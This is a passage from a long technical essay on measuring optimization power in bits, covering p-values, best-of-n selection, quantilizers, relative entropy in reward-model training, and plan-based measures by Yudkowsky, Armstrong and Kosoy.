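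In the continuous case, each extra bit halves the probability, so the scores follow an exponential distribution. Half of them are below 1 bit, and the mean is log₂ e, or about 1.44 bits. *Tables, Graphs, and Computations from Rafi & Greenland (2020)*, a post on the statistics blog Less Likely, simulates 100,000 comparisons between samples drawn from the same distribution, and the S-values follow this exponential curve.

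With eight equally likely states, the scores of X0 to X7 add up to 8.70, so a random draw has a lower mean of 1.09 bits. With only two states, the mean is half a bit. Ties and coarse lists lower scores because the tail fraction always includes all of the achieved outcome. Statisticians accept the same bias in p-values. According to *Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should* (2019), a test that rejects a true hypothesis no more often than its stated rate is usually the best one can do with discrete data.

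Rafi and Greenland warn that an S-value is evidence against the tested hypothesis combined with every assumption behind the calculation. The driver's score of 15.8 bits, for instance, depends on the assumption that three directions are equally likely at each junction. If one-way streets ruled out most of the wrong turns, a car turning at random would arrive more often, and her score would be lower. They also stress that an S-value is never evidence for a hypothesis. A score of half a bit doesn't show that nothing was optimizing, because an optimizing process may have failed, or the list of outcomes may not have allowed a higher score.

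Selective reporting can make a score worthless as evidence. *Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should* describes an experimenter who reports a p-value of 0.004, or 8 bits, but had planned to move and exclude subjects until the p-value fell below 0.005. Those 8 bits are little or no evidence of an effect. The easiest way to report optimization power selectively is to run a process many times and report only the best run.

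### Best of n, and the top fraction

Best-of-n selection draws n options at random from the reference distribution and keeps the most preferred. It is a useful benchmark because its strength is known exactly. In the continuous case, its mean score is H_n/ln 2 bits, where H_n is the nth harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

To see why, we can treat each option's score as the lifetime of a light bulb that doesn't age. Such lifetimes are exponentially distributed, as the scores are, and here they average 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. The best option's score is the lifetime of the last bulb to fail. With n bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1.44/n on average. Because the remaining bulbs haven't aged, the next failure takes another 1.44/(n − 1) on average, and so on until the last bulb, which takes another 1.44. These waits add up to 1.44 × H_n.

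A quantilizer, a deliberately limited kind of optimizer, picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. The tail fraction of its pick is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and q, so its mean score is log₂(1/q) + 1.44 bits. The table compares the two methods, with all figures in bits, and includes their relative entropy, which measures how far each method moves the probabilities from the reference distribution.

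| n | Best of n: mean score | Best of n: relative entropy | Top 1/n: mean score | Top 1/n: relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 10.8 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 10 |
| 60,000 | 16.7 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 15.9 |

For large n, the mean score of best-of-n is about log₂ n + 0.83. A process that averages 10 bits therefore does as well as picking the best of about 575 random options. The table also shows how selective reporting can inflate scores. Someone who runs a useless machine 1,024 times and mentions only the best run will report 10.8 bits on average.

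The two methods differ most in their bad runs. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 always scores at least 10 bits, whereas the best of 1,024 draws scores below 10 bits 37% of the time.

Ties also lower these figures. With the eight equally likely states, the best of four draws averages 2.1 bits instead of 3.0, and the average cannot exceed 3 bits however many draws there are.

### Why relative entropy is a different quantity

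The relative entropy of a process, in bits, is the average of log₂(p/r) over the outcomes it may produce, where p is an outcome's probability under the process and r is its reference probability. The average weights each outcome by p. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution makes each outcome in that fraction 1/q times as likely as its reference probability, so its relative entropy is log₂(1/q).

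For best-of-n, the probability density at tail fraction F is n(1 − F)^(n−1) times the reference density. The natural logarithm of this is ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − F). Under best-of-n, ln(1 − F) averages −1/n, so the relative entropy is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. The formula assumes that no outcomes tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the true value can be lower. For example, with eight equally likely states, the best of 1,024 draws is almost certain to be X7, which gives 3 bits of relative entropy instead of the formula's 8.6.

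Researchers who train language models often use relative entropy to measure the amount of optimization. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training shifts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The reference distribution is the language model's distribution over answers before this training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), for example, uses relative entropy as the "degree of optimization" and applies the formula above for best-of-n.

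But relative entropy takes no account of preferences. Suppose a language model writes "color" and "colour" equally often, and training makes it always write "colour". Each use of the word adds one bit of relative entropy, so a text that uses it ten times has moved by 10 bits. If nobody cares about the spelling, the two versions tie, and the optimization power is the same as before. A process that always brings about X0, the worst of the eight states, has a relative entropy of 3 bits and an optimization power of 0. (The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has proposed a measure that combines relative entropy with preferences.)

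In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized GPT-3 series language models against the smaller ones. As optimization went on, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the relative entropy between the optimized and original models, and α and β are constants. They chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

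Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), and used far more relative entropy than best-of-n for the same improvement. Relative entropy grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning, where each step changes the model left by the previous one. Gao and colleagues concluded that relative entropy works well for tracking one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods. They pointed out that some changes to a model increase relative entropy without raising either reward, while small, well-aimed changes can greatly alter its behaviour.

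They found that the two methods looked much more alike when they measured optimization by the smaller reward model's score. This measure is closer to optimization power because, for a given prompt, an answer with a higher score from that reward model has a smaller tail fraction under the same model's ranking.

Later researchers still use relative entropy, mostly within a single method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats that reinforcement learning uses much more relative entropy than best-of-n.

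In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) explain where the square root comes from. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that a relative entropy of K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The best of 1,024 draws has K = 5.93, so the limit is 3.4 standard deviations, and the actual average gain is about 3.2. They also prove a second limit, which depends on the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Past that limit, more relative entropy brings no further gain in true reward, so even within one method, relative entropy can overstate what the optimization achieved.

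The one firm connection between relative entropy and optimization power is that a process with low relative entropy can't have a high average score. An inequality that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof also implies that a process with a mean score of m nats, where m is at least 1, has a relative entropy of at least m − 1 − ln m nats. A process that averages 10 bits (6.93 nats) must therefore have a relative entropy of at least 5.8 bits. However, a high relative entropy doesn't guarantee a high average score.

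### From surprise to odds

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky says that the measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", because highly optimized events are strong evidence for an optimizer. A commenter replied that this looked like a familiar mistake about p-values. Updating on a result requires a likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, which is the probability of that particular result if an optimizer was at work, divided by its probability if none was. The score instead uses the probability of that result *or anything better*, and only on the assumption that there was no optimizer.

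The commenter imagined a world in which any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. In that world, a 10-bit result is evidence against the presence of an optimizer, even though chance produces a result at least that good only one time in 1,024.

The objection is correct, and it changes the numbers a great deal. For the continuous case, the table shows how strongly a result of exactly 10 bits favours various rival hypotheses over chance.

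| Rival hypothesis | Likelihood ratio for a 10-bit result |
|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 15.8 to 1 in favour |
| Best of 1,024 | 377 to 1 in favour |
| Best of a million | about 10⁴¹⁸ to 1 against |
| Quantilizer, top 1/1,024 | 1,024 to 1 in favour |
| Quantilizer, top 1/2,048 | ruled out |
| Any score from 0 to 100 bits equally likely | 14.8 to 1 in favour |
| Exponential scores, like those of chance, but with a mean of 10 bits | 54 to 1 in favour |

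The best-of-n figures come from the density n(1 − F)^(n−1) with F = 1/1,024. The ratio is highest when n = 1,024, so a 10-bit result favours best-of-n over chance by at most about 377 to 1. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) gives a general formula for this maximum, which is about 1/(ep) when the p-value p is small.

The figure of 54 comes from a better-known bound. Suppose the rival's scores are exponential but have a mean 1/ξ times as large as that of chance, with ξ between 0 and 1. Its likelihood ratio at a p-value of p is then ξp^(ξ−1). This is largest when ξ = −1/ln p, which makes the rival's mean score equal to the observed score. Substituting this value gives

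likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(−e p ln p),

which is 54.3 for p = 1/1,024. *Evidential Calibration of Confidence Intervals* (2022) attributes the bound to Vovk and to Sellke, Bayarri and Berger. In bits it comes to 5.8, the same as the minimum relative entropy for a mean score of 10 bits, because the two calculations lead to the same formula.

Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, explain that the bound also covers many other rivals that meet a certain condition. Roughly, the higher a score is already known to be, the more likely it must be to be at least one bit higher. Best-of-n doesn't meet this condition, which is why its ratio can exceed 54. The best of 1,024 draws almost always passes 1 bit, but once it has passed 10 it has only a 62% chance of passing 11, and this chance falls toward 50% at higher scores. Bayarri and colleagues also mention that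 tests that, like optimization power, measure an effect in only one direction can slightly exceed the bound in some standard settings.

They give a real example of the mistake. In a trial of an HIV vaccine in Thailand, the one-sided p-value was 0.02, or 5.6 bits, which many readers would take as 50 to 1 in favour of the vaccine. Under the assumptions the study team made when planning the trial, the likelihood ratio was 4 to 1, and no assumptions about the effect size could raise it above 8.35 to 1.

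2 to the power of the score can't be a likelihood ratio, because its average under chance is too high. When chance is the true explanation, a likelihood ratio against it averages at most 1, since otherwise somebody betting at those odds would expect to profit from a false belief. With eight equal states, 2 to the power of the score averages 2.7 under chance, and in the continuous case the average is infinite. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) gives the exact condition that a conversion has to meet. The conversion 2^(s/2 − 1), where s is the score, meets it and turns 10 bits into odds of 16 to 1. Anyone can adopt this conversion before seeing the result, whereas the figures of 54 and 377 are for rival explanations fitted to the result afterwards.

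The commenter added that Yudkowsky's claim might work if an optimizer were equally likely to produce any number of bits. In that case, each extra bit doubles the likelihood ratio, but the size of the ratio also depends on the range of possible scores. The table's ratio of 14.8 to 1 for a 10-bit result is based on a maximum score of 100 bits. If the maximum were 1,000, the same result would favour an optimizer by only 1.5 to 1.

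*Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should* defends p-values against this kind of criticism by arguing that overstated evidence comes from people misreading p-values, not from the p-values themselves. The same seems true of optimization power. "Chance would do this well one time in 1,024" remains true whatever an optimizer would have done. To judge whether an optimizer was present, one also needs to estimate what it would have achieved and how likely it was to be there. If the prior odds of its presence were 1 to 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 54 raises its probability only to about 5%.

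The correction makes little practical difference for very high scores, as long as a plausible optimizer could have scored that high. At 100 bits, the bound is about 2^92, up from 54.

### When scores add

Stuart Armstrong noted in 2012 that optimization power adds up over independent tasks if the process's preferences also treat them as independent. Suppose a process hits a target covering 1/4 of the possibilities on one task, which scores 2 bits, and a target covering 1/8 on another, which scores 3 bits. The two targets together cover 1/32 of the joint possibilities, so the combined score is 5 bits.

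This requires a particular ranking of the joint outcomes, because multiplying 1/4 by 1/8 gives the probability of doing at least as well on *both* tasks. Under a ranking by total success, some outcomes that are worse on one task and better on the other would also count as at least as good.

Suppose two tasks each have eight equally likely states, X0 to X7, and a process achieves X6 on both. The score depends on how the process ranks the 64 possible pairs of states.

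| How the process ranks pairs | Pairs at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good means at least as good on both tasks | 4 | 4 |
| By the sum of utilities, from 0 for X0 to 7 for X7 | 6 | 3.4 |
| By the sum of the two scores | 8 | 3 |
| By the first task, with the second breaking ties | 10 | 2.7 |

Only the ranking in the top row gives the sum of the separate scores. That ranking is incomplete because it doesn't rank X7 and X5 together against two X6s, so its 4 bits are the top of a range. If the process achieves X7 on both tasks, all four rankings give 6 bits, because no other pair is as good.

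Armstrong's rule fails when utilities are added up across tasks, which is probably what most people would mean by treating tasks as independent. The error grows with the number of tasks. If the utilities are symmetrical around the average, a process that gets an exactly average result on each of ten tasks scores 1 bit on each, so adding the scores gives 10 bits. But its total utility is also exactly average, so half of all joint outcomes are at least as good, and its score on the ten tasks together is 1 bit.

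A sum of scores also can't be read as a p-value the way a single score can. *Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should* says that S-values add across independent tests and that statisticians use this to combine p-values from several studies. But they then have to compare the total with the totals that chance would produce, because the scores from two runs of a useless process add up to 2.9 bits on average.

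The usual way to do this is Fisher's method. Suppose a process scores 5 bits on each of two tasks. The tail fractions multiply to c = 1/1,024, and we want the chance that two random tail fractions would have a product this small. If the first is c or less, the product is certain to be small enough, and this happens with probability c. If the first is some larger number x, the second has to be at most c/x. Adding up c/x over all values of x from c to 1 gives c ln(1/c), so the total probability is

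c(1 + ln(1/c)) = (1 + 6.93)/1,024, or about 1 in 129.

Two 5-bit results together therefore give 7.0 bits of evidence against chance, not the 10 bits you get by adding their scores. The pair's optimization power is also 7.0 bits if the process ranks pairs of results by the sum of their scores.

Likelihood ratios need no such correction. They multiply across independent results, so their logarithms add. If two independent results each favour the same rival hypothesis by 10 to 1, together they favour it by 100 to 1.

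### Running the same machine again

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* was puzzled that, if scores add, a machine's total grows each time it solves the same puzzle. Suppose the puzzle has eight equally likely states, and the machine always leaves it in the single best one. It scores 3 bits on one run and 6 on two. With enough runs its total passes any limit, although the machine gets no stronger. The commenter didn't mind that a person's total grows with every game of chess, since the games are all parts of one life. But it seemed wrong that an uploaded brain should become a hundred times as powerful because someone ran it a hundred times on the same world.

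The total of 6 bits correctly describes how much the machine has done, because two scrambled puzzles have 64 joint states and only one of those has both puzzles solved, while the average of 3 bits per run describes how well the machine does on a puzzle. If nobody scrambles the puzzle between runs, the second run adds nothing, because the puzzle is already in its best state whether or not the machine runs. The commenter suggested calling the score from a single occasion the "optimization pressure exerted" and keeping "optimization power" for the average the machine would achieve over many occasions.

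Per-run averages can also mislead, because a few runs may not be typical. In the commenter's other example, a less reliable machine reaches the second-best state twice and the best state once, which gives 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits, or about 2.3 per run. But the machine might reach the best state 99.99% of the time and have been unlucky in these runs, in which case its true average is almost 3.

The total of 7 bits also depends on counting only records that are at least as good on every run. Suppose instead that the machine adds up utilities, with 2 for the best state, 1 for the second-best and 0 for the other six. A record with two best states and one of the other six is then just as good as the machine's own, and 18 of the 512 possible records are of this kind. Altogether 25 records are at least as good, so the machine's score is 4.4 bits.

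Yudkowsky made a related observation about Deep Blue in the October post. Its programmers had to write the program only once, but the program had to find good moves in every game. He thought that people judging how impressive the wins are would rate all of them together as no more impressive than writing the program.

Both views make sense, but they use different baselines. If the baseline picks a random move at every turn, the results of separate games are independent, so each win adds its full number of bits to the total. If the baseline picks one program at random and lets it play every game, a program that wins the first game will probably win the next, so later wins add much less. Oller and colleagues used the second kind of baseline for their random networks, so the 5 bits for solving CartPole cover all 20 of a network's attempts together. If every attempt had been an independent draw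 with a one-in-thirty chance of success, 20 successes would have been worth 98 bits.

The comments on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* discuss dividing by time instead of by the number of runs, which gives a rate in bits per second. The objection there is that this rate is proportional to clock speed, and running a desk calculator a billion times faster wouldn't make it intelligent. Dividing by the number of runs avoids this problem, because a faster machine gets the same score on each puzzle.

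A per-run average also needs comparing with the average that chance would give, which is 1.44 bits in the continuous case. If a process averages 2 bits over 100 independent runs, its total is 200 bits, but a process that does nothing would total about 144 on average. By Fisher's method, the probability of getting a total of at least 200 by chance is about 2⁻¹², so the whole record scores about 12 bits.

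## Scoring uncertain results and plans

Averages over past runs cover only results that have already happened. Comparing actions in advance, or judging a choice separately from luck, requires scoring several possible results at once, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how to do that. Suppose that, with the eight equally likely states, one action brings about X6 for certain and another has an even chance of bringing about X4 or X7. X7 ranks above X6 and X6 above X4, but the ranking doesn't determine whether an even chance of moving up one step is worth an even chance of moving down two.

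A ranking is enough to compare two actions when one has at least as good a chance as the other of reaching every level, which statisticians call stochastic dominance. An even chance of X5 and X7 is better than an even chance of X4 and X6 under any utilities that fit the ranking. But neither a certain X6 nor the gamble on X4 and X7 dominates the other, because the gamble is more likely to reach X7 and less likely to reach at least X6. The two main proposals for such cases are to average the scores of the possible outcomes and to count plans instead of outcomes.

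### Averaging the scores

The expected optimization power of an action is the average of OP over the outcomes it may produce, weighted by their probabilities:

expected OP(a) = Σ P(x | a) × OP(x).

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and colleagues define an action's optimization power this way. X4 scores 1 bit and X7 scores 3, so the gamble averages 2 bits, the same as a guaranteed X6.

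Stuart Armstrong used this example in 2012 to show that averaging goes wrong. Suppose the utilities of X0 to X7 are 0 to 7, and then the utility of X7 rises to ten trillion. The gamble is now worth about five trillion on average, while getting X6 for certain is worth 6, but both actions still score 2 bits because the ranking of the eight states hasn't changed. If the utility of X6 then rises to ten trillion minus one, getting X6 for certain becomes almost twice as good as the gamble, but the scores still don't change.

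He also considered scoring the gamble as if optimization power were an entropy. The entropy of an even mixture of two distinct states is the average of their entropies plus one bit for not knowing which state it is. But uncertainty alone shouldn't raise a score, and this method would give the gamble 3 bits, as much as getting X7 for certain, even though it produces something worse half the time.

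Averaging the scores treats them as utilities, with X0 to X7 worth 0, 0.19, 0.42, 0.68, 1, 1.42, 2 and 3. These values depend on how rare outcomes at least that good are, not on how strongly the process prefers them. An even chance of the best and worst states averages 1.5 bits, more than the 1.42 bits of a certain X5. But if the process's own utilities run from 0 to 7, X5 is worth 5 and the gamble is worth 3.5, so the process gets a lower score for choosing the option it strongly prefers.

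Changing the reference distribution can also reverse a comparison, even when nobody's preferences change. If X7 had only one chance in 1,024 of happening anyway, and the other seven states shared the rest equally, the gamble on X4 and X7 would average 5.6 bits. A certain X6 would score 2.8.

A correction suggested in a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* still needs only a ranking. It subtracts the average score that the action's results would get if the action's own probabilities were the reference distribution. The certain X6 loses nothing, because that action always does at least that well. For the gamble, X7 has a tail fraction of one half under the action's own probabilities and X4 has a tail fraction of 1, so the average to subtract is half a bit. The gamble then scores 1.5 bits and the certain X6 keeps its 2. In the continuous case, the correction is always 1.44 bits, the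 average score from chance alone, so a process that does nothing gets exactly zero. The corrected score is an improvement, but it still doesn't change when the utility of X7 rises to ten trillion.

Another comment proposes comparing the action's expected utility with the utilities of outcomes drawn from the reference distribution. If those utilities follow a bell curve and the action's expected utility is one standard deviation above the mean, about 16% of outcomes are at least as good, which gives 2.7 bits. A reply objected that this is the same as Yudkowsky's definition, which uses only the ordering of outcomes, and the commenter conceded. The reply is right when the outcome is certain, but a gamble's score also depends on the sizes of the utilities. With utilities from 0 to 7, the gamble on X4 and X7 has an expected utility of 5.5, and two of the eight states are at least that good, so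 it scores 2 bits. If X7 is instead worth ten trillion, only X7 is at least as good as the gamble, and the score rises to 3 bits. The method is crude with so few outcomes, because getting X7 for certain also scores 3 bits even though it is about twice as good as the gamble.

### Treating every lottery as an outcome

Armstrong's other attempt was to include gambles among the outcomes. A lottery here is any way of assigning probabilities to the eight states, including those that make one state certain. One can spread the reference probability uniformly over all lotteries, rank them by expected utility, and find the share at least as good as the one achieved. With utilities from 0 to 7, one lottery in 5,040 is at least as good as getting X6 for certain, which therefore scores 12.3 bits. The gamble on X4 and X7 scores 8.2 bits, so the two are now in the right order.

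However, getting X7 for certain scores infinitely many bits, because no other lottery is as good and a single point in a continuous space of lotteries has a reference probability of zero. Armstrong pointed out that this causes absurd results if one also averages scores over outcomes. A lottery that gives X7 with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and X0 otherwise is worse than nearly every other lottery, but its average score would be infinite, so it would beat getting X6 for certain.

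He concluded that no rule like averaging can work, and that the list of outcomes has to include from the start any mixed result the process could bring about. This made him uneasy, because to a Bayesian a mixture only expresses uncertainty about which outcome will happen and isn't itself another outcome.

One commenter accepted the infinite score, since nobody in the real world is ever certain of a result, and saw no reason to expect averaging to work on lotteries. That answers the paradox, but the finite scores near certainty are strange too. A 99.9% chance of X7 with a 0.1% chance of X0 scores 62 bits. Cutting the chance of X0 to 0.01% raises the score to 86 bits, although expected utility goes up by less than 0.01. This happens because lotteries that make one state almost certain are very improbable under the uniform distribution over lotteries.

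Another commenter thought the mistake was starting from final states. A system chooses among outputs, and each output has an expected utility, so there is no need to list mixtures separately. Some mixtures may also be unavailable. If one output leads to X1 and another to X2, there may be no output that gives an even chance of each.

### Counting plans

Yudkowsky had already made a similar proposal in *Optimization*. To account for chance when judging a mind's wisdom, he suggested asking how many possible plans would have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's. The plan-space measure is the base-two logarithm of one over the share of plans that do. If 3 of 100 equally likely plans are at least as good as the chosen one, counting the chosen plan itself, the score is log₂(100/3), or 5.1 bits.

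To apply this to Armstrong's example, suppose there are nine equally likely plans. Eight each bring about one of the states for certain, and the ninth is the gamble on X4 and X7.

| Utilities | Expected OP of either plan | Plan-space score of a certain X6 | Plan-space score of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| The same, but X7 is worth ten trillion | 2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| X7 is worth ten trillion, and X6 one less | 2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

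The better plan now gets the higher score in every row. But the utilities serve only to rank the plans, and the size of the gap between two plans still has no effect. The middle row would be the same if X7 were worth 9. (Attempts to make the score depend on the gap as well have run into an impossibility result.)

Counting plans also separates skill from luck. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a person who wins the lottery still made a bad choice by buying the ticket. Suppose a $2 ticket has a one in ten million chance of paying $5 million, so it loses $1.50 on average. Compared with buying a random ticket, the winning outcome scores 23.3 bits. If the buyer cares only about expected dollars, and 80 of 100 ways of using the $2 are at least as good as buying the ticket, the plan scores 0.3 bits whether or not the ticket wins. Armstrong replied that his definition could handle this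 if one treats buying the ticket, with all its possible consequences, as the result achieved.

An observer often sees only the result and has to infer how good the plan was. Another commenter on the same post suggested imagining that the process had picked the best of N random plans, and asking how likely the result would be for each N. For example, if the plans' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random plan succeeds 50% of the time and the best of 100 succeeds 99% of the time. A single success therefore favours the best-of-100 hypothesis over a random pick by only about 2 to 1. If the same plan succeeds ten times in a row, the ratio rises to 10 to 1, because the best of 100 does this 91% of the time and a random plan 9%.

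### What the plan count needs

Unlike the original measure, the plan-space measure requires a utility function, because a ranking of outcomes is not enough to rank gambles on them.

It also needs a reference distribution over plans, which raises the same problems as a distribution over outcomes. If someone splits each of the three good plans above into ten versions that differ only in when they start, 30 of 127 plans are good enough, and the score falls from 5.1 bits to 2.1. Random settings of a network's weights provided such a distribution for the control tasks described earlier, but there is seldom anything similar for a company's strategy or a general's campaign.

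Whoever lists the possible plans also has to decide whose options to include. If the list contains only the plans open to one agent, the score measures how well that agent chose. If it also includes plans open only to richer or better-equipped agents, the score depends on both how well the agent chose and what it was able to do.

Finally, the observer has to rely on its own beliefs about what each plan would lead to. Yudkowsky warns that a mind smarter than the observer may have better beliefs, and the observer will then underestimate that mind's power. Suppose an observer ranks a doctor's treatment plan 40th out of 100, which gives 1.3 bits. If the plan is actually the best of the 100, because of a fact about the disease that only the doctor knows, it should score 6.6 bits.

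The main sign of this mistake, according to Yudkowsky, is that the mind's plans consistently turn out better on average than the observer expects. One unexpected recovery would be very little evidence of it. But if the observer thinks the doctor's treatment cures 60% of patients and 85 of the first 100 recover, that estimate is almost certainly wrong, since a treatment with a 60% cure rate would do that well less than one time in a million.

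An observer can also make the opposite mistake. If they share a mind's false beliefs, they will give it full credit for plans that don't work, though they should notice that its results keep turning out worse than expected.

### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy's version of the plan count replaces plans with policies. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after any series of observations. For a known goal and known beliefs, the score of a policy π is

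log₂(1 / Pr[E(U | π′) ≥ E(U | π)]).

U is the utility function, and E(U | π) is the expected utility of following π under a prior ζ over the ways the world might be. The policy π′ is drawn at random from a reference distribution ξ, and Pr is the probability that its expected utility is at least as high as that of π.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel give a definition of this form in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* and suggest simplicity priors, similar to the universal prior described earlier, for both ξ and ζ. These priors limit the damage from near-copies of a plan because describing many slightly different versions takes extra bits.

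Their version also uses a loss to be minimized instead of a utility. This loss depends on which computations the universe runs rather than on what the agent observes. The agent's beliefs can be a set of probability distributions instead of one, and a policy's score is then its highest expected loss over the set.

Kosoy has said that when the utility function and the prior are fixed, her approach is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with the policy treated as the outcome and simplicity as the measure on the space of outcomes. Her main addition is a way of handling goals and beliefs that nobody knows in advance. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, from 2023, she considers several definitions of how "agentic" a policy is. One of them takes the highest value, over all computable utility functions U and all universal computers M, of

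log₂(1 / Pr[E(U | π′) ≥ E(U | π)]) − K(U, M).

Here the computer M represents the agent's beliefs, because it determines which worlds have short programs and so get high prior probabilities. K(U, M) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the goal U and the computer M together.

Without the subtraction, every policy would count as a perfect optimizer of something, because some utility function gives 1 for behaving exactly as that policy does and 0 for anything else. But if the policy takes 300 bits to describe, so does this utility function, and the score can't be much above zero. A policy that scores 300 bits on an ordinary goal has a final score of 240 bits if the goal and reasonable beliefs take 60 bits to describe. The same correction stopped a patternless string of coin flips from counting as someone's target.

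Kosoy slightly prefers a definition that replaces the logarithm with the length of the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well. The two can differ when there are many good policies. Suppose the shortest program for a good enough policy has 40 bits, and 1,000 other good enough policies have programs of 45 bits each. The preferred definition gives 40 bits, but all these policies together have about 32 times the weight of the one with the shortest program, so the logarithm gives only about 35. Kosoy has shown that the preferred definition never gives a much lower value than the logarithm, and leaves open whether they always agree to within a constant.

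Under her preferred definition, a policy's value can't be much higher than the length of its shortest program, so she interprets the value as "how many of the bits needed to describe" the policy contribute to its agency. The value is infinite for AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes expected reward under the universal prior, because no computer program can match it.

A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objected that a powerful optimizer could get a low value. A program can be very short if it just specifies a goal and searches through possible policies for a very long time. The policy it finds may pursue the goal extremely well, but the program is only slightly longer than the description of the goal, so little remains after subtracting the description's length. Kosoy agreed that this is an important point and said it was why she regards the definition as a toy model. A realistic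 version would have to account for computation as well as length. In one such version, she adds the logarithm of the running time, so a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much as writing those n bits into the program.

She wants to use the measure to identify agents and infer their goals. A policy's candidate goals are the utility functions that give it the highest, or nearly the highest, value on the measure. In her AI safety proposal, an AI would use the measure to find the agents in its model of the universe, identify which one is its user, infer the user's utility function and act on it. All of this is still theoretical, and nobody can compute these values exactly.

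### Whether an ordering is enough

Alex Altair thinks a measure based only on a ranking is useful even if scoring gambles requires utilities, because he separates optimization from agency. He uses "optimizing" to mean only moving up an ordering, which involves no utility function. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he says that agents do need a utility function, because they have to choose between actions with uncertain results.

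In his example, the states run from A, the worst, to E, the best, and an agent in state C can choose between two gambles. One gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected value of 2.4. Raising the value of E makes the riskier gamble better, and lowering the value of A makes it worse, so the ordering alone doesn't determine which gamble is better.

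Altair argues that this problem doesn't arise in natural selection. Random mutations occur, and some of the organisms that carry them die. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, just changes the network's parameters in whatever direction reduces its error. He admits that someone might be able to describe these processes as calculating an expected utility.

Other commenters questioned the distinction. One said that an agent doesn't have to compare the gambles, since it only has to produce some action and could pick one at random. Another wondered whether optimizers without agency might also have something like utilities. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, those frequencies could serve as weights. The commenter saw that this is somewhat circular, because it defines the ball's goal by its usual behaviour and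 then measures how well that behaviour achieves the goal. Altair replied that he had never needed such weights and had been working only with deterministic systems, where events can unfold in only one way and frequencies don't arise.

Mateusz Bagiński's *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) criticizes how the idea handles uncertainty. Most interesting environments are unpredictable in practice, so comparing agents means comparing gambles. Bagiński imagines one agent that reaches the best or the third-best state with equal probability, and another that reaches either the second-best or the fourth-best. He says that an ordering gives no way to compare them. This is slightly too strong. It is true if the second agent's chance of reaching the second-best state is above one half, but otherwise the first agent dominates.

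Bagiński considers using the scores in bits as values for the states, so that they can be averaged. But the best agent is then the one with the highest expected total value over time. Finding that agent is a reward-maximization problem of the kind studied in reinforcement learning, so he doubts that the purely ordinal idea is of much use.

Adding up bits also requires a time horizon or a rule for giving later states less weight. Suppose one agent reaches X7 on the first day and leaves the world in X4 afterwards, while another keeps it in X5 throughout. The first agent has the higher total after four days (6 bits to 5.7) but the lower total after five (7 bits to 7.1).

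Even without totals, someone has to choose when to look at the state, as with the two robots whose rooms were tidy at different times of day. If the system settles down, one can look then, but someone has to decide what counts as settled. Bagiński also considers requiring that the state never get worse at any step. That would exclude any process that accepts a temporary loss for a later gain, such as a robot that empties a cupboard onto the floor to tidy it.

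In a reply that Bagiński quotes in a footnote, Altair says that one never needs to add up values over time, because only the later state matters. If an agent cares about having experienced something, its memory of the experience is part of the later state, so the ordering can account for it. Altair notes that this works less well when the agent's mind isn't part of the state, as in Bagiński's setup.

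Bagiński seems right about comparing agents in advance, and the ten-trillion example shows that converting ranks to bits doesn't avoid the problem, since the resulting values reflect rarity instead of preference. His argument doesn't affect the measure's original use, scoring a result after it has happened. Even in an unpredictable world, only one outcome occurs, and an ordering and a reference distribution are enough to calculate how improbable a result at least as good would have been by chance. The problem of choosing when to measure is harder to avoid. A chess game has a last position, but a company or an ecosystem keeps changing, so its score depends on when someone measures it.

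## Variants that count how much better

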